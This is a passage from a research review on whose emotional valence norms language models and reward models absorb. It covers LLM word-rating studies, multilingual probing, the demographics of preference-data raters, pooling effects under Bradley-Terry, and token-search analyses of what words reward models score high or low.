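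The prompt also steered the model by giving "pedophile", "AIDS" and "wreck" as examples of words rated 1, and "vacation", "fantastic" and "laugh" as examples of words rated 9. "Vacation" is near the top of Warriner and colleagues' American ratings. A prompt based on Xu and colleagues' Chinese ratings might have included "filial piety" instead.

A model's repeated ratings also understate how much people disagree. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared repeated GPT-4o ratings of words and images with those of human participants. For one set of images, the average valence ratings correlated at 0.89, but GPT-4o's ratings varied less from one repetition to the next than people's ratings varied from person to person. Repeated GPT-4o ratings are therefore a poor substitute for ratings from many people, particularly for a word such as "solitude"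 that people may rate differently.

Models also match the order of human word ratings more easily than they match how people use the scale. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, had four models rate 695 words that children learn early. Across 21 features, including valence, the models often kept the human order but compressed or stretched the scale. For arousal, even the order matched poorly, with correlations below 0.45. The prompt included "You are a native English speaker" but did not name a country, so it did not specify which country's English speakers the model should represent.

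Valence and arousal can also correlate differently in models' ratings than in people's. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the two in human norms but −0.16 in GPT-4's ratings.

### A test with Singapore English

If a model has a default population, its ratings should fit other populations less well until the prompt mentions them. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* (Siew, Chang and Wong, 2025) tested 283 words and phrases from colloquial Singapore English, such as "suay" (unlucky) and "paiseh" (embarrassed). The valence norms came from 90 students at the National University of Singapore.

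When the researchers used a nearly unchanged version of Martínez and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.42. When the prompt described the items as Singapore English, the correlation rose to 0.78. The model had evidently learned a good deal about how Singaporeans use these words, but the general prompt did not elicit that knowledge. Even the better prompt fell short of the 0.92 correlation between ratings from two halves of the student panel.

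This is good evidence that GPT-4o does not treat Singapore English as its default, but it doesn't show that the model switched from American to Singaporean valence norms. Nearly half of the items come from Hokkien, a Chinese language, and almost a quarter from Malay, so the model may not have recognised them without the hint. A clearer test would use words that both populations know well, such as "city" or "obedience", ask the model for American and Singaporean ratings separately, and compare each set with new ratings from people in both places.

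### Real differences and habits in using the scale

Two models can give a word different ratings because they treat that word differently, or because one gives higher numbers to everything. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these possibilities using 74.9 million ratings from ten open models. The ratings covered 14 properties of words, including valence, and the researchers asked for each one five times. They split every rating into parts:

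rating = overall average + consensus about the word + model's bias + model's idiosyncrasy on that word + noise

Each valence score is a model's rating of how positive a word is, from 0 to 3, minus its separate rating of how negative the word is. Suppose the overall average score is 0 and the models' average for "solitude" is −0.5. If one model scores words 0.3 higher than average, we would expect it to give "solitude" −0.2. If its five scores for the word average 1 instead, the difference of 1.2 is its idiosyncrasy on that word, and the variation among the five scores is noise.

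Idiosyncrasy accounted for 4.8% of the variance in valence ratings, the lowest share of any property, compared with 22.6% for arousal and an average of 16.9% across all 14 properties. The 4.8% was still far more than chance would produce. At that share, once a model's general bias is removed, its rating of a word typically differs from the consensus by about a fifth of the ratings' overall standard deviation (√0.048 ≈ 0.22).

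The choice of model therefore matters less for valence than for arousal, although a small overall share could still hide large differences on a few contested words. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that people agree, because the models may have learned from much of the same text. Kriegmair and Wulff report correlations of 0.48 to 0.67 between the models and human norms, but those figures average all 14 properties, including humour and the age at which people learn a word, so they don't show that agreement on valence is weak.

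All ten models had been further trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4o is also a finished assistant. Their ratings could therefore reflect either the original training text or this later training. Researchers need to examine base models to find out what a reward model inherits at the start.

### Could the models have memorised the norms?

Many valence norms are available online, so models may have trained on the files that researchers use to test them. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn that a model could then reproduce the published ratings but rate new words less well, and they describe three ways to check for this.

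The most direct way to check whether a model trained on a set of ratings is to search its training data, which is possible only when developers publish it. One of Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models, OLMo 3.1, has published training data. Researchers can also test a model on ratings that are very unlikely to be in its training data, preferably ones they have just collected themselves. They can also use software that looks for signs that a model trained on a particular text, though Conde and colleagues note that this can miss cases.

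Trott used the last two checks on GPT-4 and found no sign of memorisation. However, the ratings that appeared after GPT-4's training measured iconicity (how much a word's form resembles its meaning), so they don't rule out memorisation of the valence norms. Siew and colleagues' results are more relevant. They published their ratings in November 2025 and used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.78.

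In ValNorm, Toney-Wails and Caliskan also tested vectors built from English texts of each decade from 1800 onwards, and these correlated with the 1986 ratings at between 0.75 and 0.82. The nineteenth-century texts can't have contained those ratings, so ordinary writing is enough to produce broad agreement. Memorisation could still raise a modern model's score from good to nearly perfect.

Memorisation would also change what a match means. A model that had memorised Warriner and colleagues' lexicon would have learned those American crowdworkers' judgements, but it might use them only when a prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 9. A reward model scoring a reply to a bereaved user never receives such a prompt.

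### Looking for valence inside a model

A probe does not require prompting the model for ratings. Researchers run text through the model, record its internal activity at a chosen word, and train the probe to predict that word's valence from the recording. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about valence, but the model may not use that information when it writes or scores a reply.

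Some valence information is present before the model processes any context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, examined the fixed vectors that the language model RoBERTa assigns to its 50,265 vocabulary entries. They sorted the vectors into 200 clusters by similarity. One cluster contained words such as "horrible" and "disgusting", and another contained "fantastic" and "amazing". But not every cluster was organised by valence, since "sadness" and "excitement" appeared in the same one.

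Ries and colleagues asked whether the valence inside a model matches that of speakers of each language or mainly that of English speakers. They studied three base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Mistral's Ministral-3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Their texts were personal stories from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, in which people described how they felt. They took the 200 most common emotion words in each of four languages (English, Spanish, French and Mandarin) and up to 20 passages containing each word.

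They scored the English words with version 2.1 of Mohammad's NRC lexicon and the Spanish words with a list of 14,031 words. For French they used MEmoLon, a computer-generated lexicon, and for Mandarin they used Chinese Valence-Arousal Words (CVAW).

| Language | Lexicon | Source of the scores | Share of the emotion words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | NRC VAD v2.1 | Crowdworkers, many in the United States | 98.5% |
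| Spanish | List of 14,031 words | Native speakers | 80% |
| French | MEmoLon | Computed from English ratings | 100% |
| Mandarin | CVAW | Four trained annotators | 89% |

### How minimum description length probing works

An ordinary probe can do well by memorising its training examples. Ries and colleagues therefore used minimum description length probing, which also measures how much data the probe needs.

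Suppose two people both have the model's internal activity for 4,000 passages, but only one has the valence scores and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a small batch, and both train the same probe on it. The probe predicts the next batch, so she sends only the corrections. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat.

The corrections take many bits until the probe's predictions become accurate. The probe may need thousands of examples to reach that point, but it needs fewer if the activity encodes valence clearly. Ries and colleagues report the result as compression, which is higher when the scores are easier to recover.

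Valence was easier to recover than arousal in all three models. In Ministral 3, valence was harder to recover from Mandarin than from the other languages, whereas in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, it was about as easy to recover from Mandarin as from French and Spanish. Ries and colleagues suggest that Ministral 3 was trained on relatively little Mandarin, but they inferred this because the developers do not publish the mix of languages in the training data.

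### Native scores or English scores?

The researchers then changed the scores but kept the original text. Each model translated the Spanish, French and Mandarin emotion words into English, and the researchers gave each word the average English score of its translations. A Spanish passage containing *triste* would thus keep its Spanish wording but receive the score of "sad". They trained new probes and calculated how far the change closed the gap with English:

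recovery = (C_translated − C_native) / (C_English − C_native)

Here C is compression. C_native uses the language's own lexicon, C_translated uses the same text with English scores, and C_English uses English text with English scores. If the three values were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, recovery would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. Zero means the English scores made no difference. When English has the highest compression, a negative result means the English scores made valence harder to recover. The measure becomes unstable if C_English and C_native are almost equal, because the denominator is close to zero.

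For French and Spanish words, English valence scores were easier to recover than scores from the words' own language. Ries and colleagues take this as a sign that English-centred valence is more prominent in these models than the judgements of French and Spanish speakers. For Mandarin, recovery was about zero in Ministral 3 and negative in Gemma 3's early and middle layers. In Qwen3, using English scores generally made valence harder to recover.

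The French result is weak because no French speaker rated the French lexicon. In *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*, Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020) built MEmoLon starting from Warriner and colleagues' American ratings. They machine-translated each English word into the target language and gave the translation the English word's score. They then trained a model to predict these scores from the target language's word vectors, and used its predictions as the final lexicon.

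The supposedly French scores are thus derived from American ratings by machine translation and statistical prediction. When English scores outperform them, the most likely reason may be that these two steps made them less accurate. Buechel and colleagues checked their method against human ratings in 12 languages, but not in French. Ries and colleagues acknowledge that French lacks full native ratings.

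The Spanish result is better evidence because Spanish speakers did rate that list. But English scores could be easier to recover for reasons unrelated to culture. Averaging the scores of several translations removes some noise, and the Spanish list lacked a fifth of the emotion words. The raters may also have used their scales differently. A stronger test would take words that Spanish and English speakers reliably rate differently and check which group's ratings better fit the model's activity on Spanish text.

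The Mandarin result has a similar weakness in the other direction. English scores may have helped less because the translations were poorer, rather than because the models had learned Chinese speakers' judgements. CVAW is also a narrow sample of those judgements. Toney-Wails and Caliskan explain that its four annotators were trained in the circumplex model, Russell's circular arrangement of emotions.

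### Differences between languages inside the models

Ries and colleagues also compared emotion words without using valence scores. They measured how similar the models' internal representations of the words were and compared these similarities with Jackson and colleagues' groupings of emotions that share a word. In all three models, the English, French and Spanish similarities matched the Indo-European grouping, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, more closely than the Mandarin similarities did. The models had therefore learned something about how each language organises emotions, rather than applying the English organisation to every language.

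The languages also had a lot in common. The researchers put all 800 words into one network, adjusted for the similarity between words from the same language, and looked for clusters. In the middle layers, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell into the same cluster, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance. "Happy", "grateful" and their translations in the other three languages shared a cluster.

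The differences between individual words are less clear. "Angry" was among the five closest words to English "frustrated" in every model. The words closest to Spanish *frustrado* were mostly words for discouragement, distress and despair, which fits Soriano and Ogarkova's findings with people. But *furieux* (furious) was among the five closest words to French *frustré* in every model, so the evidence that *frustré* describes a weaker, more helpless feeling is mixed.

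For pride, Ries and colleagues report more negative neighbours in Mandarin than in English. The contrast is clearest in Gemma 3, where the Mandarin word's neighbours included "ashamed" and "guilty" while the English word's neighbours were all positive. In Ministral 3, "ashamed" was close to "proud" in both languages. In Qwen3, the Mandarin word's closest neighbour can mean either "proud" or "arrogant", but its other four neighbours were positive. Words for opposite feelings often appear in similar sentences, so a model could place "proud" near "ashamed" without representing pride as unpleasant.

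## Whose judgements go into the preference data?

A base model learns which words are pleasant before it is trained as a reward model. It then learns from preference data which replies are better. Small groups of contractors supplied the judgements in some of the best-known early datasets, and later projects recruited thousands of people from dozens of countries. But language models now supply many of the labels used to train open reward models, so people make only a small share of the judgements in some datasets.

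### The human raters

OpenAI published the nationalities of two early groups of raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 45% of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey were American and 30% were Filipino. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, the company hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. A satisfaction survey sent with the demographic one had 19 respondents, so 22% probably means four people.

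DeepMind's raters for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, and most of the 270 who answered a survey announced on Discord were men, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The dataset doesn't separate the choices by rater, so researchers can't check whether some raters consistently preferred a different kind of reply.

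To include a wider range of people, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile that includes the rater's age, religion, country and personal values. The group is still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Of the 1,303 raters covered in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), 68.5% are listed as White.

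Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected preferences in a wider range of languages. Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how much raters disagree.

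A preference dataset can have raters in many countries while a few countries supply most of the judgements on ordinary conversation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Of the raters for its general conversations, 57% were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Canada. Raters in Egypt and India mostly judged code, while those in China, South Korea and Taiwan mostly judged replies in languages other than English. If an English-speaking user's message about a death were in the general part, the people judging the replies would mostly be in North America or the United Kingdom.

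Much less is public about the raters behind commercial assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) relies on the InstructGPT paper for what is known, noting that OpenAI discloses few details. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, but job advertisements don't show who judges emotional conversations. Christian and colleagues wrote the same year that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so outsiders could not examine what these models had learned from such raters.

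### How guidelines and choices of reply limit raters

Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's raters no guidelines on what makes a good reply, which is unusual. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters detailed instructions on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which it revised during the project.

Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters score each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. Warmth and tact have no score of their own, though a rater can count them under helpfulness, which covers any quality the other scores miss. When two replies seem equally good, raters should lean slightly towards the shorter one, so a rater could choose between two consoling replies by their length rather than by how well they console.

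Raters must also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. One of the examples is "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" They must even skip a request for an imagined dialogue between a psychologist and a patient with self-harm tendencies. The rule may be prudent, but it removes many conversations in which people most need support. The reward model then has to score such conversations based on what it learned from other data.

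Written standards can also limit raters chosen for their local knowledge. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, used bilingual raters to judge whether replies were culturally appropriate. It told them to consult the written standards in borderline cases, where their own judgement would probably add most. The Indian group had only 12 people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Pluralis is a test rather than training data, but similar instructions for preference data would limit raters in the same way.

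Raters can only choose among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about how healing takes time. If the language model never writes the religious reply, raters can't choose it, and the preference data won't show that anyone wanted it.

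Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People varied widely in whether they preferred replies with traditional or secular values, and in how much weight they gave to security or self-expression. In English, the models almost always favoured secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies from one model included at least one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

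These are general values, not emotion norms, but the same problem could affect consolation. If a model almost always tries to cheer people up, raters who prefer replies that focus on the grief may have to choose the less cheerful of two cheerful replies.

### Do raters' backgrounds affect how they judge emotional tone?

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies on five qualities, including emotional awareness. Black participants rated the replies' emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated it 27% higher than liberals did. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or age, and the paper highlights no difference between Americans and Germans.

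The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale. For example, if a White participant had a 50% chance of rating a reply 4 or higher, a similar Black participant would have about a 59% chance. The difference is noticeable, but the two groups would still often give the same rating.

The study used only prompts about gender and did not test consolation. Many of the prompts came from collections designed to expose harmful or biased behaviour, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering. Liberals and conservatives may have disagreed about the politics of a reply as much as about its emotional tone.

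Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservative or Black participants, who had given higher ratings. One possible reason for the gap is that generous raters also give good marks to weak replies, which leaves the model less to learn from.

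Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may be closer to how liberal and White participants judge emotional awareness. If so, the models trained on Black participants' ratings might have received lower scores for responding the way those participants prefer.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found less variation. Its 550 raters read scenarios and chose the better of two actions, one of which expressed a particular trait. All the recorded demographic groups chose that action at similar rates. But groups with the same overall rate can still choose differently in particular scenarios, and the paper recommends including a broader range of cultures.

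Evidence on general preferences is stronger. Kirk and colleagues found that a model's rank depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, while Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. But in a simulation where 100 people chose one model for everyone, non-White Americans were worse off when the group was all White Americans than when it was representative.

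The closest evidence on consolation is Koopmann-Holm's study of sympathy cards, which suggests that American and German raters would choose different consoling replies. To test this directly, researchers could ask people in several countries to compare such replies, then train a separate reward model on each country's choices.

### What happens when developers pool the ratings

Suppose that group A makes up 80% of raters and prefers the cheering reply to the bereaved woman 75% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20% and prefers it only 30% of the time. The developer combines their choices without recording who belongs to which group:

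pooled preference = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the two replies that best fits a preference rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive gap means the cheering reply scores higher.

| Raters | Prefer the cheering reply | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 75% | 1.10 |
| Group B alone | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both groups pooled | 66% | 0.66 |

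The pooled model gives the higher score to the reply that most of group B rejects, so its sign is wrong for that group. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would not help. The sign would change only if group B made up more than 56% of the raters.

Filtering for agreement can widen the gap further. At least three people rate each HelpSteer3 pair on a scale from −3 (strongly favours one reply) to 3 (strongly favours the other). Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most and discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points. They regard such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something.

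If three people from the mixed pool judge each of many similar pairs, and everyone answers either 2 or −2, the rule discards every split vote. Among the pairs that remain, the cheering reply wins 0.66³ / (0.66³ + 0.34³), or 88% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.66 to 1.99. The rule removes careless ratings, but it also makes a divided pool look nearly unanimous.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is whether a rater belongs to group A or B.

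The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. Leaving out the grants benefits the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal, but a comparison records only which reply someone chose, not how much the choice mattered to them.

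The same could happen with consolation. If everyone in group A gained one unit of comfort from the cheering reply and everyone in group B lost ten, the average effect would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The cheering reply would do more harm than good but still win 80% of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

They also prove that standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count when raters compare every pair equally often. A reply's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, so the ranking depends on which other replies are available. Suppose the alternatives include a list of bereavement leave rules. Sixty percent of raters rank the cheering reply first, the reply that acknowledges grief second and the list last. The other 40% rank the acknowledging reply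 first, the list second and the cheering reply last.

The cheering reply beats each alternative 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. The acknowledging reply beats the cheering one 40% of the time and the list 100% of the time, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the acknowledging reply higher, although most raters prefer the cheering one. If raters had never seen the list, the cheering reply would have scored higher. How a reward model ranks emotional replies can depend on which replies raters compare as well as on who the raters are.

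Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of hidden context in Anthropic's HH data. The hidden context was the instruction raters received, which was to choose the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the more harmless reply in the other. The researchers trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores, then estimated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. It explained 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Differences in raters' emotion norms could have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test for this.

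### When a language model is the rater

A developer can also show a language model two replies and ask which is better. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model judges replies against written principles. Ali and colleagues object that such principles fix the values in advance and bypass disagreement among people. Outsiders can at least read and criticise the principles, but the model still has to interpret them, just as crowdworkers interpret guidelines.

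Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 replaced human raters in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) combined several public datasets into about 82,000 pairs and listed who or what had judged each part.

| Part of the Skywork data | Pairs | Share | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People |
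| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |

People therefore judged about 17% of the pairs, but that figure overstates their influence on emotional tone. The WildGuardMix labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether the reply refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences using a fixed rule that favoured refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, about 9% of the total, reflect people's ratings of how helpful a reply was.

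For Magpie, language models wrote both the prompts and the replies. ArmoRM scored five replies to each prompt, and the highest-scoring reply became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Half of the selected pairs are about mathematics and fewer than 8% involve requests for advice, so the data contain relatively little about people's feelings. Of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, three came from Skywork and a fourth was ArmoRM. Agreement among these four about an emotional reply is weaker evidence of a shared human judgement than agreement among models with unrelated raters.

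Preference datasets have since grown much larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and AI systems together. A few thousand people could not carefully read that many pairs, so most of the judgements must come from AI systems.

When a language model replaces human raters, the labels reflect its own valence and emotion norms. GPT-4o's ratings of Singapore English suggest that a model may use its default standards when it isn't told whose to use. How far GPT-4 or ArmoRM favours cheerful replies to grieving users is an open question.

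A single model that labels a whole dataset is also more like Nielsen, who scored AFINN alone, than a panel of raters. If the model chose the cheering reply 95% of the time, the fitted gap would be 2.94, compared with 0.66 for the mixed group of people. The labels would look very consistent only because one judge made them all.

Researchers already know of some biases in machine judges. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to answer like it. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored replies from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, so they lowered the small model's scores. They could make that correction because they expected the larger models to write better replies, but developers have no comparable expectation about how cheerful a reply to a mourner should be.

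Developers could ask the model to judge as a German or Mexican rater would, but they would need to check its answers against those of real people. Wang and colleagues know of no evidence on how well language models acting as specialist raters match the specialists' preferences. Tests of cultural awareness can also rely on a model in place of people. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test covering ten cultures. Human annotators checked 200 sets of replies for each culture, but GPT-4o replaced them for the full test, so any cultural misunderstanding it shared with the models that wrote the replies could have gone unnoticed.

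## Which words do reward models score high and low?

To find out what reward models learn about words, researchers gave ten open models words to score. Pleasant words scored high when the question called for something good, and the base model affected which pleasant words scored highest. These experiments did not compare the scores with valence ratings from different populations, so they can't show whose sense of "pleasant" the models learned.

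### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search in 2025. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol that a model handles as one unit. They gave each reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Each model built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each one built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. This produced a complete ranking of one-token answers rather than a ranking of a sample.

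The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and came from near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Their raw scores can't be compared across models because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. For example, the average token scored about −30 on one model and about 17 on another. The researchers therefore compared rankings or looked at patterns within each model.

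The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "bliss". It also placed "sonder" near the top, a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and its other high-scoring words included "love", "opportunity", "discovery" and "imagination".

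The two models' lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs, obscenities and words for violent crimes, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both kinds of token are bad answers, but only the first kind is unpleasant, so a low score can mean that a token is offensive, is nonsense or doesn't answer the question.

### Do pleasant words always score higher?

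Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with two sentiment lexicons, Nielsen's AFINN and the Bing Liu list. Positive words scored higher than negative ones on both. They fitted separate lines to AFINN's positive and negative words to see how much the score rose with each point of sentiment. In eight of the ten models, the line was steeper for positive words, so the score changed more between a mildly pleasant word and a very pleasant one than between a mildly unpleasant word and a very unpleasant one.

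Agreement among eight of the ten models could be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least eight would agree about 11% of the time. The researchers' test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, was significant (p < 0.05). But it treats the models as ten independent cases, even though several share a developer, a base model or training data.

The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They also tested whether common words score higher, using word frequencies from a large collection of British English.

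| Question asks for | Steeper line | Common words score higher | Same, after allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | Positive words, 8 of 10 models | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | Positive words, 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | Negative words, 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

When the question asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the steeper line also moved to the negative words, but only half of the models showed this. The change of direction is more important because it means that the reward models had learned which words are pleasant and used that information to score whether a word answered the question, rather than simply adding points for pleasantness.

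A test with whole sentences supports the same conclusion. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five reward models, two of which were also in the token search, on pairs of situations where one was more pleasant than the other. With a fixed question that did not mention pleasantness, the models scored the more pleasant situation higher 42% to 59% of the time, close to guessing. When the question asked for a pleasant situation, they did so 69% to 79% of the time.

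A reward model that gives "happy" a high score as the greatest thing ever won't necessarily favour a reply containing "happy" to the bereaved woman who keeps crying at work. That depends on what the model has learned about good answers to people in mourning, which a search for the greatest thing ever doesn't measure.

Scores for the greatest thing and the worst thing were not exact opposites. Some answers, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both questions, while many others, such as code fragments, scored badly on both. Asking only for the greatest thing also reveals little about how a reward model orders unpleasant words, because "lonely" and "murder" are both poor answers. Researchers interested in that order need to ask for the worst thing as well.

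### Common words

Christian and colleagues compare the frequency effect to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suggest that the frequency effect carries over from the base model, which has learned to expect common words.

Pleasant words are also more common in English than unpleasant ones, which could produce the same pattern. When the researchers controlled for sentiment, the number of models with a clear frequency effect fell from ten to two for "best" but rose from seven to eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore seems to explain much of the effect for "best", although this analysis covered only words with a sentiment score, and using fewer words makes any effect harder to detect. Sentiment can't explain the effect for "worst", where being pleasant lowers a word's score.

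A reward model may score "holiday" above "felicity" partly because "holiday" is more common. Any comparison between reward scores and valence norms needs to account for word frequency, especially if one population's favourite words are also more common.

### Comparison with 1.8 million public votes

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. The site turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which works much like the Bradley-Terry formula. The data covered 1,805,124 votes by 12,515 users on 7,530 items. For this comparison, the reward models scored answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

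The reward models' rankings were much more similar to each other than to the voters' ranking. The average Kendall correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the voters. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the voters did so for about 64%. Chance would give 50%.

Voters ranked the universe first, while its average rank across the models was 320. Breathing was about 17th for the voters and 321st for the models. The models gave more of their top places to feelings and ideals, and five of the ten put "unconditional love" first. Christian and colleagues suggest that a system that learns about the world only through text may undervalue things like breathing. The format could also have contributed, since voters compared two illustrated items and the models scored one phrase at a time. Some top answers look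 like noise, such as "sports bra" for one model and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

The comparison with EloEverything shows that a reward model can do well on a leaderboard and still match a large set of public choices only moderately well. Those choices can't be treated as a population's valence norms, because nobody knows who the 12,515 users were, and people may rank technology highly because it is important, even if they don't find it pleasant.

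### Low scores for some identity groups

Some of the largest gaps between the voters' and models' rankings involved terms for groups of people. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the voters and 6,591st on average among the models. Terms for gay people and Black people were also among the lowest-scoring tokens in the search for the greatest thing ever.

These low scores may reflect avoidance of the topic rather than a negative view of the groups. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the highest- and lowest-scoring two- and three-token answers on the small Gemma-based model. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the model had simply learned that the word was negative, it should have given the word a high score as an answer to "worst".

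The researchers think training for harmlessness may be responsible. If a group's name appears mostly in replies that raters rejected as hateful, the reward model can learn to penalise the name along with the hatred. Developers document their training data too poorly for the researchers to confirm this. Whatever the cause, this could affect users who mention their own identity, because the reward model might give a lower score to a reply that repeats the word.

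Later evidence on stereotypes is mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and found that leading ones tended to give higher scores to sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion than to sentences that repeat them. For gender and occupation, the stereotyped sentences tended to score higher. Training seems to have reduced some biases more than others. Averaging over all four topics can hide this difference because the opposing tendencies cancel out.

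### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from two models and one question. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it was part of a wider pattern, using a dictionary of words for agency and communion, two broad dimensions psychologists call the Big Two. Agency concerns achieving one's own goals, and its words include "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion concerns forming and keeping relationships, and its words include "love", "family" and "friends".

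The researchers tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, 27 positive and 27 negative. They varied the adjective ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), the scope ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and the request for a short answer. For each model and question, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

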